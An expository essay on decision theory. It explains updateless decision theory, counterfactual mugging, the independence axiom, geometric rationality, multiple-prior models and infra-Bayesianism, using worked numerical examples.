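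The switch is less strange if dependence comes in degrees. In Newcomb's problem, let d be the amount by which one-boxing, rather than two-boxing, raises the probability of a full box in the FDT calculation. One-boxing is better when d × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, so the recommendation changes when d passes 0.001, although the value of one-boxing changes smoothly on either side of that point. The walker with the umbrella also changes her mind abruptly when the probability of rain passes one half. She can get that probability from a forecast, but neither FDT paper explains how an agent could work out d.

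## The view that the agent should choose a policy without updating

FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares define it already judges acts by the prior, but it needs a graph that shows what depends on the agent's decision function. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't need one. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai represented each way the world might be as a computer program. The agent considers how those programs would run if its own algorithm returned different outputs. Yudkowsky had not yet published timeless decision theory, so Dai tried to combine ideas then circulating on an online forum with a few of his own.

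### World programs

Dai's agent has the program S, which returns an output Y for each input X, and a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on. A world program may call S as a subroutine and use its output. A world program's execution history is everything that happens when it runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a number to each list of execution histories E = ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, with one history for each world program.

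When the agent receives X, it proceeds as follows:

1. It supposes that S returns some output Y on input X.
2. It forms a probability distribution over the lists of histories that might result.
3. It multiplies the probability of each list by its utility and adds up the products.
4. It repeats this for every other output, then returns the output with the highest total.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the total as

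EU_X(Y) = the sum over E of M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would have the histories in E if S returned Y on X. M stands for the agent's "mathematical intuition", the subroutine that handles its logical uncertainty. McAllister notes that M need not have access to the code of the world programs, as long as it can assign probabilities to their histories. Dai calls even the expected-utility formula a temporary placeholder.

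No prior over worlds appears in the formula, because it is hidden in U. Suppose the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another. Its utility function then has the form

U(E) = w₁u₁(E₁) + w₂u₂(E₂) + …,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to one. These weights serve as the prior probabilities of the worlds, and the agent never revises them. M covers a separate uncertainty, about what each program will do when it runs.

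### Why the agent rules out no world

An agent that conditionalises on X gives probability zero to every world where it does not observe X, then scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds. A UDT agent skips both steps. In ordinary cases, both agents make the same choices.

Before the forecast, the walker with the umbrella gives probability 0.5 to a "rain" forecast followed by rain and 0.1 to a "rain" forecast followed by sunshine. The two possibilities with a "dry" forecast share the remaining 0.4. Suppose she receives a "rain" forecast and does not update. Carrying the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, plus whatever she would get on average in the worlds with a "dry" forecast. Leaving it is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1, plus the same amount. Because that amount is the same for both options, she can ignore the worlds with a "dry" forecast without deciding that they are impossible. An updating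 agent would also divide 3 and 1 by 0.6, getting 5 and about 1.7, but this does not change which option is worth more.

Dai's agent can therefore ignore a world program if that program never calls S with input X and nothing else in it depends logically on what S returns for X. The second requirement matters most because in some worlds the agent never observes X, but something else works out what the agent would do if it did. A UDT agent keeps those worlds, which an updating agent would discard.

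### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of such a world comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. In Dai's version, if the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid if asked, and if so gives it $10,000. The agent first hears about the game after the coin has landed heads. Omega will never return, and paying will do no good.

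Dai writes the game as a short program that takes the result of the toss and starts the agent with a balance of $100. If Omega predicts perfectly, the final balances are:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would pay if asked | 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 |
| The agent would refuse | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying has a higher expected value than refusing, by 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the agent has seen heads, paying costs it $100.

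A UDT agent that receives the input "heads" still gives each world a weight of one half. In the tails world nobody asks it for money, but Omega's prediction there depends on what S returns for "heads". The agent therefore counts the $10,000 and pays. The policy of paying has the higher expected value even if Omega is not very accurate, as long as being a payer raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

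A CDT agent conditions on heads and refuses to pay, because paying can only cause it to lose $100. An EDT agent may see its own payment as excellent evidence that Omega would have predicted payment. But Omega rewards that prediction only on tails, which now has probability zero, so the EDT agent also refuses.

An agent that updates and then chooses its algorithm's output also refuses, even if it would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The traveller's rescue depends on his decision function, so he recomputes the probability of rescue. The coin toss does not depend on the agent's decision function, so the probability of heads stays at 1 and paying loses $100. An agent using timeless decision theory refuses for this reason. An agent using FDT in its published form does not condition on the toss, and it pays.

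An updating agent can still pay if it suspects that it is a simulation. Suppose that on tails Omega predicts the agent's choice by running a simulation of the agent that sees heads. Generalised thirding then gives an agent that sees heads an even chance of being that simulation. For a CDT agent with these beliefs, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, the same as before the coin toss. This argument doesn't apply to an agent that is sure it is real.

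### Commitments made late

Nesov points out that an agent who knew of the game in advance could arrange to pay, for instance by signing a contract that costs it $1,000 if it refuses Omega. Whether it would sign depends on its theory and on the timing. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice first and tosses the coin afterwards:

| When the agent can bind itself | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Binds itself | Binds itself |
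| After the prediction, before the toss | Refuses | Binds itself |
| After seeing heads | Refuses | Refuses |

Between the prediction and the toss, a CDT agent cannot influence Omega's prediction, so it sees a contract binding it to pay as only an even chance of losing $100, an expected loss of $50. An EDT agent at the same moment treats signing the contract as evidence that Omega predicted it would pay, so it values the contract at close to $4,950. A UDT agent does not need the contract because it will pay anyway.

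One can therefore describe UDT as a way of keeping commitments that the agent never made. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* considers an agent that makes retroactive commitments, dated to about the time it came into existence and knew the basic facts about its universe. The essay argues that an agent with limited computing power could not have thought through every possible commitment at that time, but can work out later which ones would have been valuable.

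The value of a policy depends on the prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p, and will otherwise play Omega's game. Under this prior, paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p) dollars and refusing is worth 10,000 × p dollars, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. With p = 0.4, a UDT agent refuses Omega's request even though it can see that it has met Omega, because No-mega's gift depends on how it answers Omega. Critics of UDT think that payoffs in worlds the agent has ruled out should not count.

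### How the best policy reproduces Bayesian prediction

Dai's urn example shows that an agent can make Bayesian predictions without applying Bayes' rule. A world program draws the urn's five red and five white balls one by one. Before each draw, it calls S with the colours drawn so far, and S returns a number q between 0 and 1 as its prediction that the next ball will be red. The program then adds log₂(q) to the score if the ball is red, or log₂(1 − q) if it is white. The agent wants the highest average score over all possible orders of the balls.

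Suppose the input is "red", meaning that one red ball has come out. Orders that begin with two reds have a total prior weight of 2/9, and orders that begin with red and then white have a weight of 5/18. The agent's answer to this input affects the average score only through

2/9 × log₂(q) + 5/18 × log₂(1 − q).

An expression of the form a × log₂(q) + b × log₂(1 − q) is highest when q = a/(a + b). Here that is (2/9)/(2/9 + 5/18) = 4/9, the same figure that conditionalisation gives. The orders that begin with white keep their original weight, but S never receives the input "red" in those orders, so they do not affect the best q. The division by a + b comes from maximising the score, so the agent does not need a separate step to rescale its probabilities.

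The same calculation for every other input shows that the best policy always returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the balls came out red, red, white, white, red, red, red and then white three times. The predictions were 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5, 1/4 and then three zeros, for a total score of about −7.98. Any other order would have given the same total, because the 252 possible colour sequences are equally likely and the probabilities this policy gives to the colours that actually appear always multiply to 1/252, whose logarithm is about −7.98. An agent that always answered 1/2 would score −10.

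Dai adds that S could approximate these predictions by brute force. It could generate random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best. After enough attempts, it would probably find one close to the Bayesian answer.

### When the two procedures agree

The umbrella and the urn both meet the condition under which updating leads to the best policy: what the agent does after one observation has no bearing on its payoff after another. If f(x) is what a policy f prescribes on observing x, the ex ante value of f is then

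EU(f) = the sum over x of P(x) × EU(f(x) | x).

An agent that updates can therefore maximise each term separately. Counterfactual mugging breaks the condition because the payoff on tails depends on f(heads).

Hanany and Klibanoff observe that economic models routinely treat a multi-stage problem as equivalent to a single ex ante choice to which the agent is committed. They say the primary justification for updating by Bayes' rule is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent's later choices agree with its ex ante plan. Updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps the ex ante choice even where updating would lead to a different one.

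The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A traveller who chooses a road in the morning and a hotel in the evening makes two observations in the same world, and how good the hotel is may depend on the road. In *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) explains that the ordinary method still works if the traveller starts from the last decision and reasons backwards. She finds the best hotel for each road, then the best road given those hotels. This works in any finite game that contains only her own decisions and chance events, provided she remembers what she has seen and done.

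AlephNeil identifies two ways the method can fail. A forgetful player may reach the same state of information more than once, as the absent-minded driver does. Or the game may contain what AlephNeil calls "telepathic robots", which act according to what the player would do in some situation, whether or not the player ever reaches it. For both kinds of game, AlephNeil reduces UDT to choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility.

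### Turning predictors into players

AlephNeil argues that the two kinds of game are the same for anyone who thinks that a person does not differ in principle from an automaton that functions identically. Wherever a robot follows the player's strategy, one can replace it with the player herself, in the same state of information. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a game in which the agent acts whether the coin lands heads or tails, without knowing which. Saying "pay" costs her $100 on heads and earns her $10,000 on tails, and hardly anyone would refuse.

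The same replacement turns Parfit's hitchhiker into the absent-minded driver. Suppose the driver who finds the traveller samples his strategy once and rescues him if the sample says "pay". AlephNeil suggests utilities of 0 for being left in the desert, 10 for reaching the city without paying and 9 for reaching it and paying. If the traveller pays with probability p, his policy is worth

p × [9p + 10(1 − p)] = 10p − p²,

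which is highest when he always pays. Paying corresponds to driving on at an exit. The man on the motorway has payoffs of 4 and 1 where the traveller has 10 and 9, which is why he should drive on with a probability of only 2/3.

A UDT agent on the motorway gets the 2/3 by maximizing the ex ante value of its policy, without considering which exit it has reached. It also needs no self-locating probabilities to avoid the Dutch books against Sleeping Beauty. Under the prior, the policy of accepting the waking bets has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 in Hitchcock's book, and 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 40 = −10 in Briggs's and Conitzer's. The agent therefore refuses the bets in each case, regardless of whether halfers or thirders are right about the coin.

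The smoking lesion problem is harder to fit into this scheme. In Dai's picture, the decision-maker controls the code of S, but a lesion that makes people smoke must have determined part of that code in advance. AlephNeil concludes that UDT disregards the correlation between the lesion and the choice and recommends smoking, as FDT does. A commenter who otherwise praised the account thought that redescribing the problem this way looked like cheating.

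### The numbered copies

Dai's first version of UDT chooses the best output for the input it has received, which is not always the same as choosing the best policy. He found the difference in the letter game, where two numbered copies receive $10 each only if one names A and the other names B.

Suppose an agent sees 1 and considers what its copy will say if the agent says A. If its mathematical intuition implies that the copy will also say A, then by symmetry the copy will say B if the agent says B, and both answers look worthless. If its intuition instead implies that the copy will say B, then by symmetry the copy will say A if the agent says B. Both answers then look worth $10, so the agent may as well say A. But the copy that sees 2 reasons the same way and also says A, so they get nothing.

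McAllister sets out Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1. The agent puts its input aside and considers whole policies, which are functions f that assign an output to every possible input. The mathematical intuition now gives M(f, E), the probability that the world programs would have the histories in E if the agent implemented f. The agent calculates

EU(f) = the sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

for every f, finds the policy f* with the highest total, and returns f*(X). In the game with the numbered copies there are four policies:

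| Says on seeing 1 | Says on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |

The last two policies are equally good, so the agent needs a rule for breaking the tie, such as alphabetical order. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and choose the same policy, which gives each copy a different letter.

The original version can also fail when there is no tie to break. Suppose someone shows the agent the result of a coin flip and lets it choose $10 or $20, but pays only if the agent would have made the same choice on the other result. The best policy is to take $20 in both cases. However, an agent that chooses only its output for heads must estimate what it would do on tails. If it gives probability r to taking $10 on tails, and thinks its choice on heads does not affect r, then the expected payoff is 10r dollars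 for choosing $10 and 20(1 − r) dollars for choosing $20. It therefore takes $10 whenever r is above 2/3. An agent using UDT1.1 does not need this estimate, because it chooses both outputs at once.

The repair makes the search much larger. With two possible outputs and twenty possible inputs, the first version compares two options for the input it has received, while UDT1.1 compares more than a million policies. But as McAllister notes, this calculation does not depend on the input. The agent can do it once, remember f*, and use each later observation only to look up the corresponding output.

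### Copies and designers with different aims

UDT1.1 assumes that all copies share one program and one utility function. Dai had found a problem with the second assumption years earlier. *SSA and game theory* (Dai, 2002) describes two copies of one person, A and B, who must each choose option 1 or option 2 without knowing which copy they are. If A chooses 1, the person wins a good television, and otherwise a worse one. If B chooses 1, the person wins a stereo, and otherwise a good television. She prefers either television to the stereo, but she prefers a good television and a stereo to two televisions.

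A copy that gives itself an even chance of being A or B, and values only the prize its own choice would bring, chooses option 2. The person then ends up with two televisions. Dai had earlier suggested that each copy should consider itself to be both A and B, which leads to option 1 and the prizes the person likes best. In the 2002 post he withdrew this suggestion and argued that game theory could also justify option 1, because a copy that expects the other to choose 1 does best to choose 1 as well.

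His other reason was a prisoner's dilemma in which the players have forgotten who they are. Each serves one year if both cooperate and five years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector serves three months and the other player ten years. A player who considers herself to be both would cooperate. Dai took this to contradict intuition, because whichever player she is, she would serve less time by defecting while the other cooperates. UDT as he later formulated it gives no answer until someone specifies the utility function. If the function counts both sentences equally, the agent cooperates. If a player cares only about her own sentence, her preference is hard to write as a function of execution histories, because a complete history of the world does not indicate which player is "me".

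In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks what would happen if two people each designed an AI, and the two AIs later met in a prisoner's dilemma without being able to read each other's code. Each designer receives his AI's score. If both AIs run UDT and know it, they will cooperate. But Dai thinks the designers' decisions are independent, so each would do better by making his AI defect, even if this meant adding an exception to its algorithm. Another commenter replies that the designers are reasoning about the same question in much the same way, so their decisions are logically linked even though they are physically independent.

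Dai also considers a rule that would need no exceptions. The AI imagines that its designer had enough time and computing power to write down the best output for every possible input, and returns what the designer would have written for its input X. This AI also follows a policy chosen in advance, but the designer's decision theory determines which policy. If the designer follows CDT, his AI will pay in counterfactual mugging only if Omega makes its prediction after he has written the code. If the designer follows UDT, his AI will pay no matter when Omega makes the prediction, because even an earlier prediction depends on what the designer's own algorithm returns.

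## The view that expected utility itself must be generalised

Updateless decision theory evaluates whole policies instead of single acts, but it still ranks them by a weighted average. Some theorists think that the averaging needs to change as well. It depends on the independence axiom, one of four axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in the 1940s. Take any gambles A, B and C, and any probability p above zero. According to the axiom, an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers

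pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C,

where pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

Dai questioned the axiom in *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), two months before he wrote up UDT. He thought it reasonable if p is the probability that a certain world is the actual one, because only one world is actual and he saw no reason for C to affect the choice between A and B. But if p is the probability of being one copy and not another, A and C both happen. What happens to one copy may then physically affect the other, or the agent may care about the combination of A and C.

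### The vaccine game

Dai illustrates the second possibility with a game. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your clone wake in identical rooms, each with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works.

Suppose that exactly one of the vaccines works, and that each has a probability of 1/2 of being that one. Neither copy knows which it is, so both press the same button:

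| Button | If vaccine A works | If vaccine B works | Chance that a given copy is immune | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both immune | Neither immune | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | Neither immune | Both immune | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | Original immune | Clone immune | 1/2 | 1 |

You should obviously press C, but no utilities assigned copy by copy give that answer. If "I am immune" is worth 1 and "I am not immune" is worth 0, every button is worth 1/2. Assigning utilities to the vaccines doesn't help either. Let u(A) be the value of "I get vaccine A" and u(B) the value of "I get vaccine B". A copy that thinks it equally likely to be the original or the clone values button C at ½u(A) + ½u(B), which can't be higher than both u(A) and u(B). Independence requires this result, because an agent that is indifferent between two prizes must also be indifferent between either prize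 and a gamble on the two. But "I get vaccine A" has no fixed value, because it is worth more if the other copy gets vaccine B.

You could instead assign utilities to global outcomes, such as "both of us get vaccine A". Button C is then worth 1 and the others 1/2. But C leads to the same global outcome whichever copy you are, so the probability of being the original no longer matters. Dai concluded that such probabilities would need a new meaning within an extended decision theory. He wrote that until they have one, it is not completely clear what people are disagreeing about when they argue over Sleeping Beauty.

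This conclusion assumes that you choose for both copies at once. A causal agent treats the other copy's choice of button as fixed, so it can still use the probability of being the original. If it expects the other copy to press C, pressing C is worth 1. Pressing A is worth 1 if the agent is the original and 1/2 if it is the clone, an average of 3/4. The causal agent therefore presses C too, but it also has to value global outcomes to get this answer.

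### From copies to possible worlds

Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, replied to Dai that the axiom fails for every kind of uncertainty. He thought it was a good approximation only for agents that can't work out what would have happened in other worlds.

In Nesov's example, a coin toss determines which of two agents will exist. Each could produce either 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. Each agent's values receive an expected 5 units if both agents would serve themselves, and 15 if both would serve each other. The agents can't communicate or make a deal, since only one of them will ever exist. But if each can work out how the other would reason, he thinks they should cooperate as though they had traded. On this view, what the existing agent should do depends on what the other would have done had it existed instead.

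Preferences in counterfactual mugging also seem to violate independence. Once the coin has landed heads, keeping $100 (A) is better than paying it (B). But when each option is combined with an even chance of tails (C), an agent that pays does better. The agent therefore appears to prefer A to B, but ½B + ½C to ½A + ½C.

However, C isn't the same on both sides, because an agent that would pay gets $10,000 on tails, while one that would refuse gets nothing. A commenter on Dai's post made a similar objection to Nesov, arguing that if possible futures seem to interact, someone has represented them incorrectly.

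### Independence over whole policies

Nesov suggested that the agent choose its whole strategy in a single decision, with the constraint that it act the same way in situations it can't tell apart. UDT1.1 does much the same, and the independence axiom can still hold for choices between whole strategies. The policy of paying Omega is an even gamble between final balances of $0 and $10,100, while the policy of refusing leaves the agent with $100 for certain. An agent can rank these gambles by expected utility without violating any axiom. In the vaccine game, the policy of pressing C guarantees that someone is immune, which is better than an even chance.

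A commenter on Ihor Kendiukhov's essay *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) defends UDT by arguing that an agent that chooses policies does have a utility function, though over different things from a CDT agent's. Kendiukhov agrees that UDT's apparent violations may come only from looking at choices in isolation.

This defence gives up much of what made the axiom useful. Ordinarily, the axiom lets an agent work out how good an act would be in each world separately and then combine the results. Under this defence, the agent must compare complete policies, and it can ignore another world only after checking that nothing there depends on its choice. The defence also weakens Dai's original reason for accepting independence, which was that only one world is actual. An agent that pays Omega acts for the sake of a world it knows isn't actual, so it needs some other reason to accept the axiom.

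UDT doesn't even require independence between worlds, because Dai's utility function need not be a weighted sum over them. A parent with two children and one car to give may prefer to toss a coin for it rather than give it to either child outright. Independence forbids this preference if she doesn't mind which child gets the car. But a UDT agent would toss the coin if it assigned utility 1 to a pair of histories in which different children get the car on heads and on tails, and 0 to a pair in which the same child gets it both times.

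Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that even an agent that chooses complete plans should satisfy independence. If one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive to you, and the other would make it no less attractive, you should already find the plan more attractive than you do now. Fallenstein added that if the parent cares about tossing the coin, the description of the outcome should include the toss. Kendiukhov accepts the argument for an agent that surveys all possible histories at once, but denies that every rational agent must reason that way. He also objects that if outcomes can include anything an agent might care about, no pattern of choices could violate independence.

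An updateless agent has another answer to Fallenstein, who considers how attractive the plan would be after each result and assumes that the agent's present view should agree with those later ones. An updateless agent never re-evaluates its plan after a result, so it has no later views for its present view to agree with.

### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant goes further and calls expected utility maximisation a mistake in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*. Every argument he knows for it assumes that an agent stops caring about a possible world once an observation rules that world out. He thinks theorists who rejected this assumption in counterfactual mugging should have gone back and questioned utility theory too. UDT could start from any complete ranking of gambles, even one that violates independence, and choose the policy that leads to the highest-ranked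 gamble.

Garrabrant offers an alternative to expected utility in *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational* (2022). A geometrically rational agent has several utility functions U₁, U₂ and so on, with values between 0 and 1, and gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to one. It works out the expected utility of a gamble L according to each function, then combines the results by multiplication:

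V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × EU₂(L)^w₂ × …

With only one utility function, this is ordinary expected utility.

His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like much more than either. Suppose the couple give equal weight to these utilities:

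| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 |

If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston, which is worth √(0.4 × 0.4) = 0.40, over Atlanta, which is worth √(0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.35. But suppose they are choosing a fallback in case Bob doesn't get the job. With Atlanta, Alice's expected utility is 0.44 and Bob's is 0.84, so the plan is worth √(0.44 × 0.84) ≈ 0.61. With Boston, the figures are 0.40 and 0.88, and the plan is worth about 0.59, so they choose Atlanta. Adding the same chance of California to both options has reversed their preference, which violates independence.

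If the job falls through, Garrabrant's couple decline to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston, though someone might expect them to pay it. They decline because Bob has already done so well in the worlds where he gets the job. They would decline even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston beforehand, because they follow the plan they would have made.

No predictor is involved, and what Alice and Bob choose after bad news has no effect on their life in California. An updateless agent that maximised expected utility could therefore ignore California, just as the walker could ignore the "dry" forecasts. Alice and Bob can't, because their preferences about what to do in one world depend on what happens in the other. Geometric rationality therefore links choices that copies and predictors don't.

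A geometric agent may also strictly prefer to randomise. If one outcome is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, and another is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, then each outcome has a geometric value of 0, but a coin toss between them has a value of 1/2. The rule needs more information than expected utility does, because the agent has to know what counts as zero for each of its utility functions. Adding a constant to all of Alice's utilities does not change how a weighted average ranks the options, but it can change how a product ranks them.

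### When an agent has no single prior

Economists had already studied violations of independence in agents without copies. In one version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg devised in 1961, someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 others, which are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on black than on red. But if yellow also wins, they would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be more probable than red and the second requires the opposite.

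Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that such an agent has a set of priors, C, and judges each act by the prior that makes it look worst:

V(f) = the minimum over q in C of [the sum over s of q(s) × U(f(s))].

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, work through an example in which the agent's priors allow for anything from 30 to 50 red balls. A winning bet pays 1. Suppose the agent hears whether the ball is yellow before it has to bet. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent might apply Bayes' rule to every prior in the set, which gives these values:

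| Payoff on yellow | Bet | Value before hearing | Value after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Black | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| 0 | Red | 1/4 | 3/7 |
| 1 | Black | 7/12 | 4/9 |
| 1 | Red | 2/3 | 3/7 |

If yellow pays 1, the agent plans to bet on red and then bets on black.

Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, notes that agents sensitive to this sort of ambiguity must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. An agent that keeps consequentialism ignores the payoff on yellow once it hears "not yellow", and so switches from red to black. It may then want to avoid free information. Beforehand, it values the bet on red at 2/3 and the bet on black at 7/12. It knows it would choose black after the news, so it would pay up to 1/12 not to hear it. Galanis proves that information is never unwelcome exactly when the agent satisfies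 one half of dynamic consistency, which requires that it weakly preferred beforehand whatever it weakly prefers after the evidence.

Hanany and Klibanoff preserve dynamic consistency. Their agent applies Bayes' rule to only some of its priors, selected according to the problem it faces. If yellow pays 0, it keeps the priors with at most 40 red balls, and after it learns that the ball is not yellow, a bet on black is worth 1/2 and a bet on red 3/7. If yellow pays 1, it keeps the priors with at least 40 red balls, and after the same news red is worth 1/2 and black 4/9, so in both cases the agent carries out its plan.

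Hanany and Klibanoff show that the agent can't always stick to its plan by keeping only the prior with exactly 40 red balls, which makes the bets equally good. They add a third bet that pays 19/36 on black or red and the usual amount on yellow. This bet is not the best plan in either problem, but after "not yellow" it is worth 19/36 for certain. To stick to its plan, the agent must then give black a probability of at least 19/36 if yellow pays 0, and give red at least that much if yellow pays 1. No single belief does both, because the two probabilities would sum to more than 1. So the agent's belief about the ball must depend on what it would have won had the ball been yellow.

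The payoff on yellow is the same whichever bet the agent makes, so it is not logically linked to the agent's policy as Omega's prediction is. A payoff in a ruled-out world matters here only because the agent is unsure of its prior.

The worst-case rule could also help an agent that doesn't know how strong a logical link is. In a prisoner's dilemma, an FDT agent needs the probability d that its twin's choice follows the agent's own decision function. Suppose the agent knows only that d is between 0.5 and 0.9, and that a twin whose choice doesn't follow this function cooperates half the time. With the payoffs used for exact copies, the lowest expected payoff is 2.25 for cooperating (when d is 0.5) and 2.15 for defecting (when d is 0.9). An agent using the worst-case rule therefore cooperates, although an agent certain that d was 0.5 would defect.

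### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor use the same worst-case rule in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose environment may be too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. When an infra-Bayesian agent updates, it keeps its priors and records what each one led it to expect in the worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

After learning E, the agent takes each prior q and gives an act f the score

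the sum over s in E of q(s) × U(f(s)), plus b(q),

where b(q) is the sum, over all states s outside E, of q(s) times the utility that the agent's plan would have yielded there. It values f at the lowest of these scores. Finally, it rescales the values so that a sure payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is worth 1. Rescaling doesn't affect which act is best, so the agent always ranks acts as it did before the evidence. If there is only one prior, b(q) adds the same amount to every act, and the agent chooses as it would by Bayes' rule.

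When yellow pays 0, b(q) is zero for every prior, so under the rule black is worth 4/7 and red 3/7 after "not yellow". When yellow pays 1, b(q) is the probability of yellow. Before rescaling, red is worth 2/3 and black 7/12, as at the start. A sure payoff of 0 is worth 1/4, because yellow has a probability of at least 1/4 under every prior. After rescaling, red is worth (2/3 − 1/4)/(1 − 1/4) = 5/9 and black 4/9, so the agent still chooses red.

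A sceptic asked why the agent should care what its past self thinks about a world that it now knows isn't the real one. Kosoy answered that one could ask the same about Bayes' rule. If priors are subjective, why should present beliefs be related to earlier ones in any particular way? She thinks it is worth asking what happens if the earlier self can enforce its opinions. An agent with one prior then follows Bayes' rule, and an agent with many follows Kosoy's rule.

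Worst-case reasoning does badly in Newcomb's problem if the agent simply treats the contents of the opaque box as unknown. One-boxing might yield nothing and two-boxing always yields at least 1,000 dollars, so the agent takes both boxes. Kosoy and Diffractor avoid this by using one hypothesis for each policy that the predictor might have expected. If the agent does something that contradicts a hypothesis, it counts its payoff under that hypothesis as infinite:

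| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Agent takes both | Infinite | 1,000 |

The worst case is now $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. The infinite payoffs only keep the agent from considering cases that can't occur. In counterfactual mugging, they are used together with the record of ruled-out worlds. After heads, b(q) is $5,050 under the hypothesis that Omega expected payment and $50 under the other. Paying is therefore worth $5,050 and refusing $100, the same as before the toss.

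The device works only if a wrong hypothesis would eventually conflict with what the agent does. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor leaves the second empty because he expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the million. An agent that would take only one never sees the million, so it never contradicts the hypothesis that it would take both. In the worst case it gets $1,000, the same as an agent that would take both boxes, so the rule no longer favours one-boxing. If the predictor sometimes fills the box regardless of his prediction, however, the agent can contradict the hypothesis, and one-boxing is better again.

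### The debate in 2026

Kendiukhov's essay compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to prove before they found that other geometries were consistent too. He relies on a 1988 theorem by Peter Hammond which, like Ghirardato's, derives expected utility's separation between branches from dynamic consistency and consequentialism. Kendiukhov would keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism, arguing that an agent that carries out its original plan can't be exploited through a series of trades.

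Kendiukhov also defends people who violate independence in the problem that Maurice Allais described in 1953. Most people prefer a guaranteed million euros to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × U(1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × U(5 million), and the second requires the opposite. Kendiukhov thinks both preferences are reasonable, because only the first choice involves giving up a guaranteed million.

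One commenter pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with another of Kendiukhov's claims, that a safety net makes it reasonable to take more risk. In Allais's problem, people take less risk when the rest of the gamble pays a million than when it pays nothing. The objection leaves Kendiukhov without a clear rule for when to depart from independence, though it doesn't show that rationality requires independence.

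In reply to the essay, Dai wrote that UDT came partly from asking what happens without the independence axiom. He traced it to his 2009 post and Nesov's extension of the argument. UDT provisionally uses expected utility to handle mathematical uncertainty, and Dai wrote that, as far as he knew, the right way to handle it was still an open problem.

In a sequel, Kendiukhov says that people who answered him by citing UDT were often addressing a different question from his. He separates three:

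- How should an agent score a gamble?
- Which gamble does an act or policy yield?
- How should choices at different times fit together?

Expected utility is an answer to the first question. CDT, EDT and FDT differ mainly on the second. Resolute choice is an answer to the third. UDT's choice of a policy from the prior is relevant to the second and the third.

Counterfactual mugging shows why the first question matters even to someone who has answered the others. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads but offers only $200 on tails. An updateless agent whose utility is proportional to money pays, because that policy gains it $50 on average. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a more cautious way of scoring gambles, which starts from the worst payoff and gives reduced weight to the chance of doing better. If the weight is the square of the probability, the policy of paying is worth −100 +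 (1/2)² × 300 = −25 dollars, so an equally updateless agent that scores gambles this way refuses.

The second question matters more in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, an FDT agent that uses the squared weights values one-boxing at $980,100 (0.99² × $1,000,000) and two-boxing at $1,100 ($1,000 + 0.01² × $1,000,000). It therefore still takes one box, while a CDT agent with the same caution still takes both.

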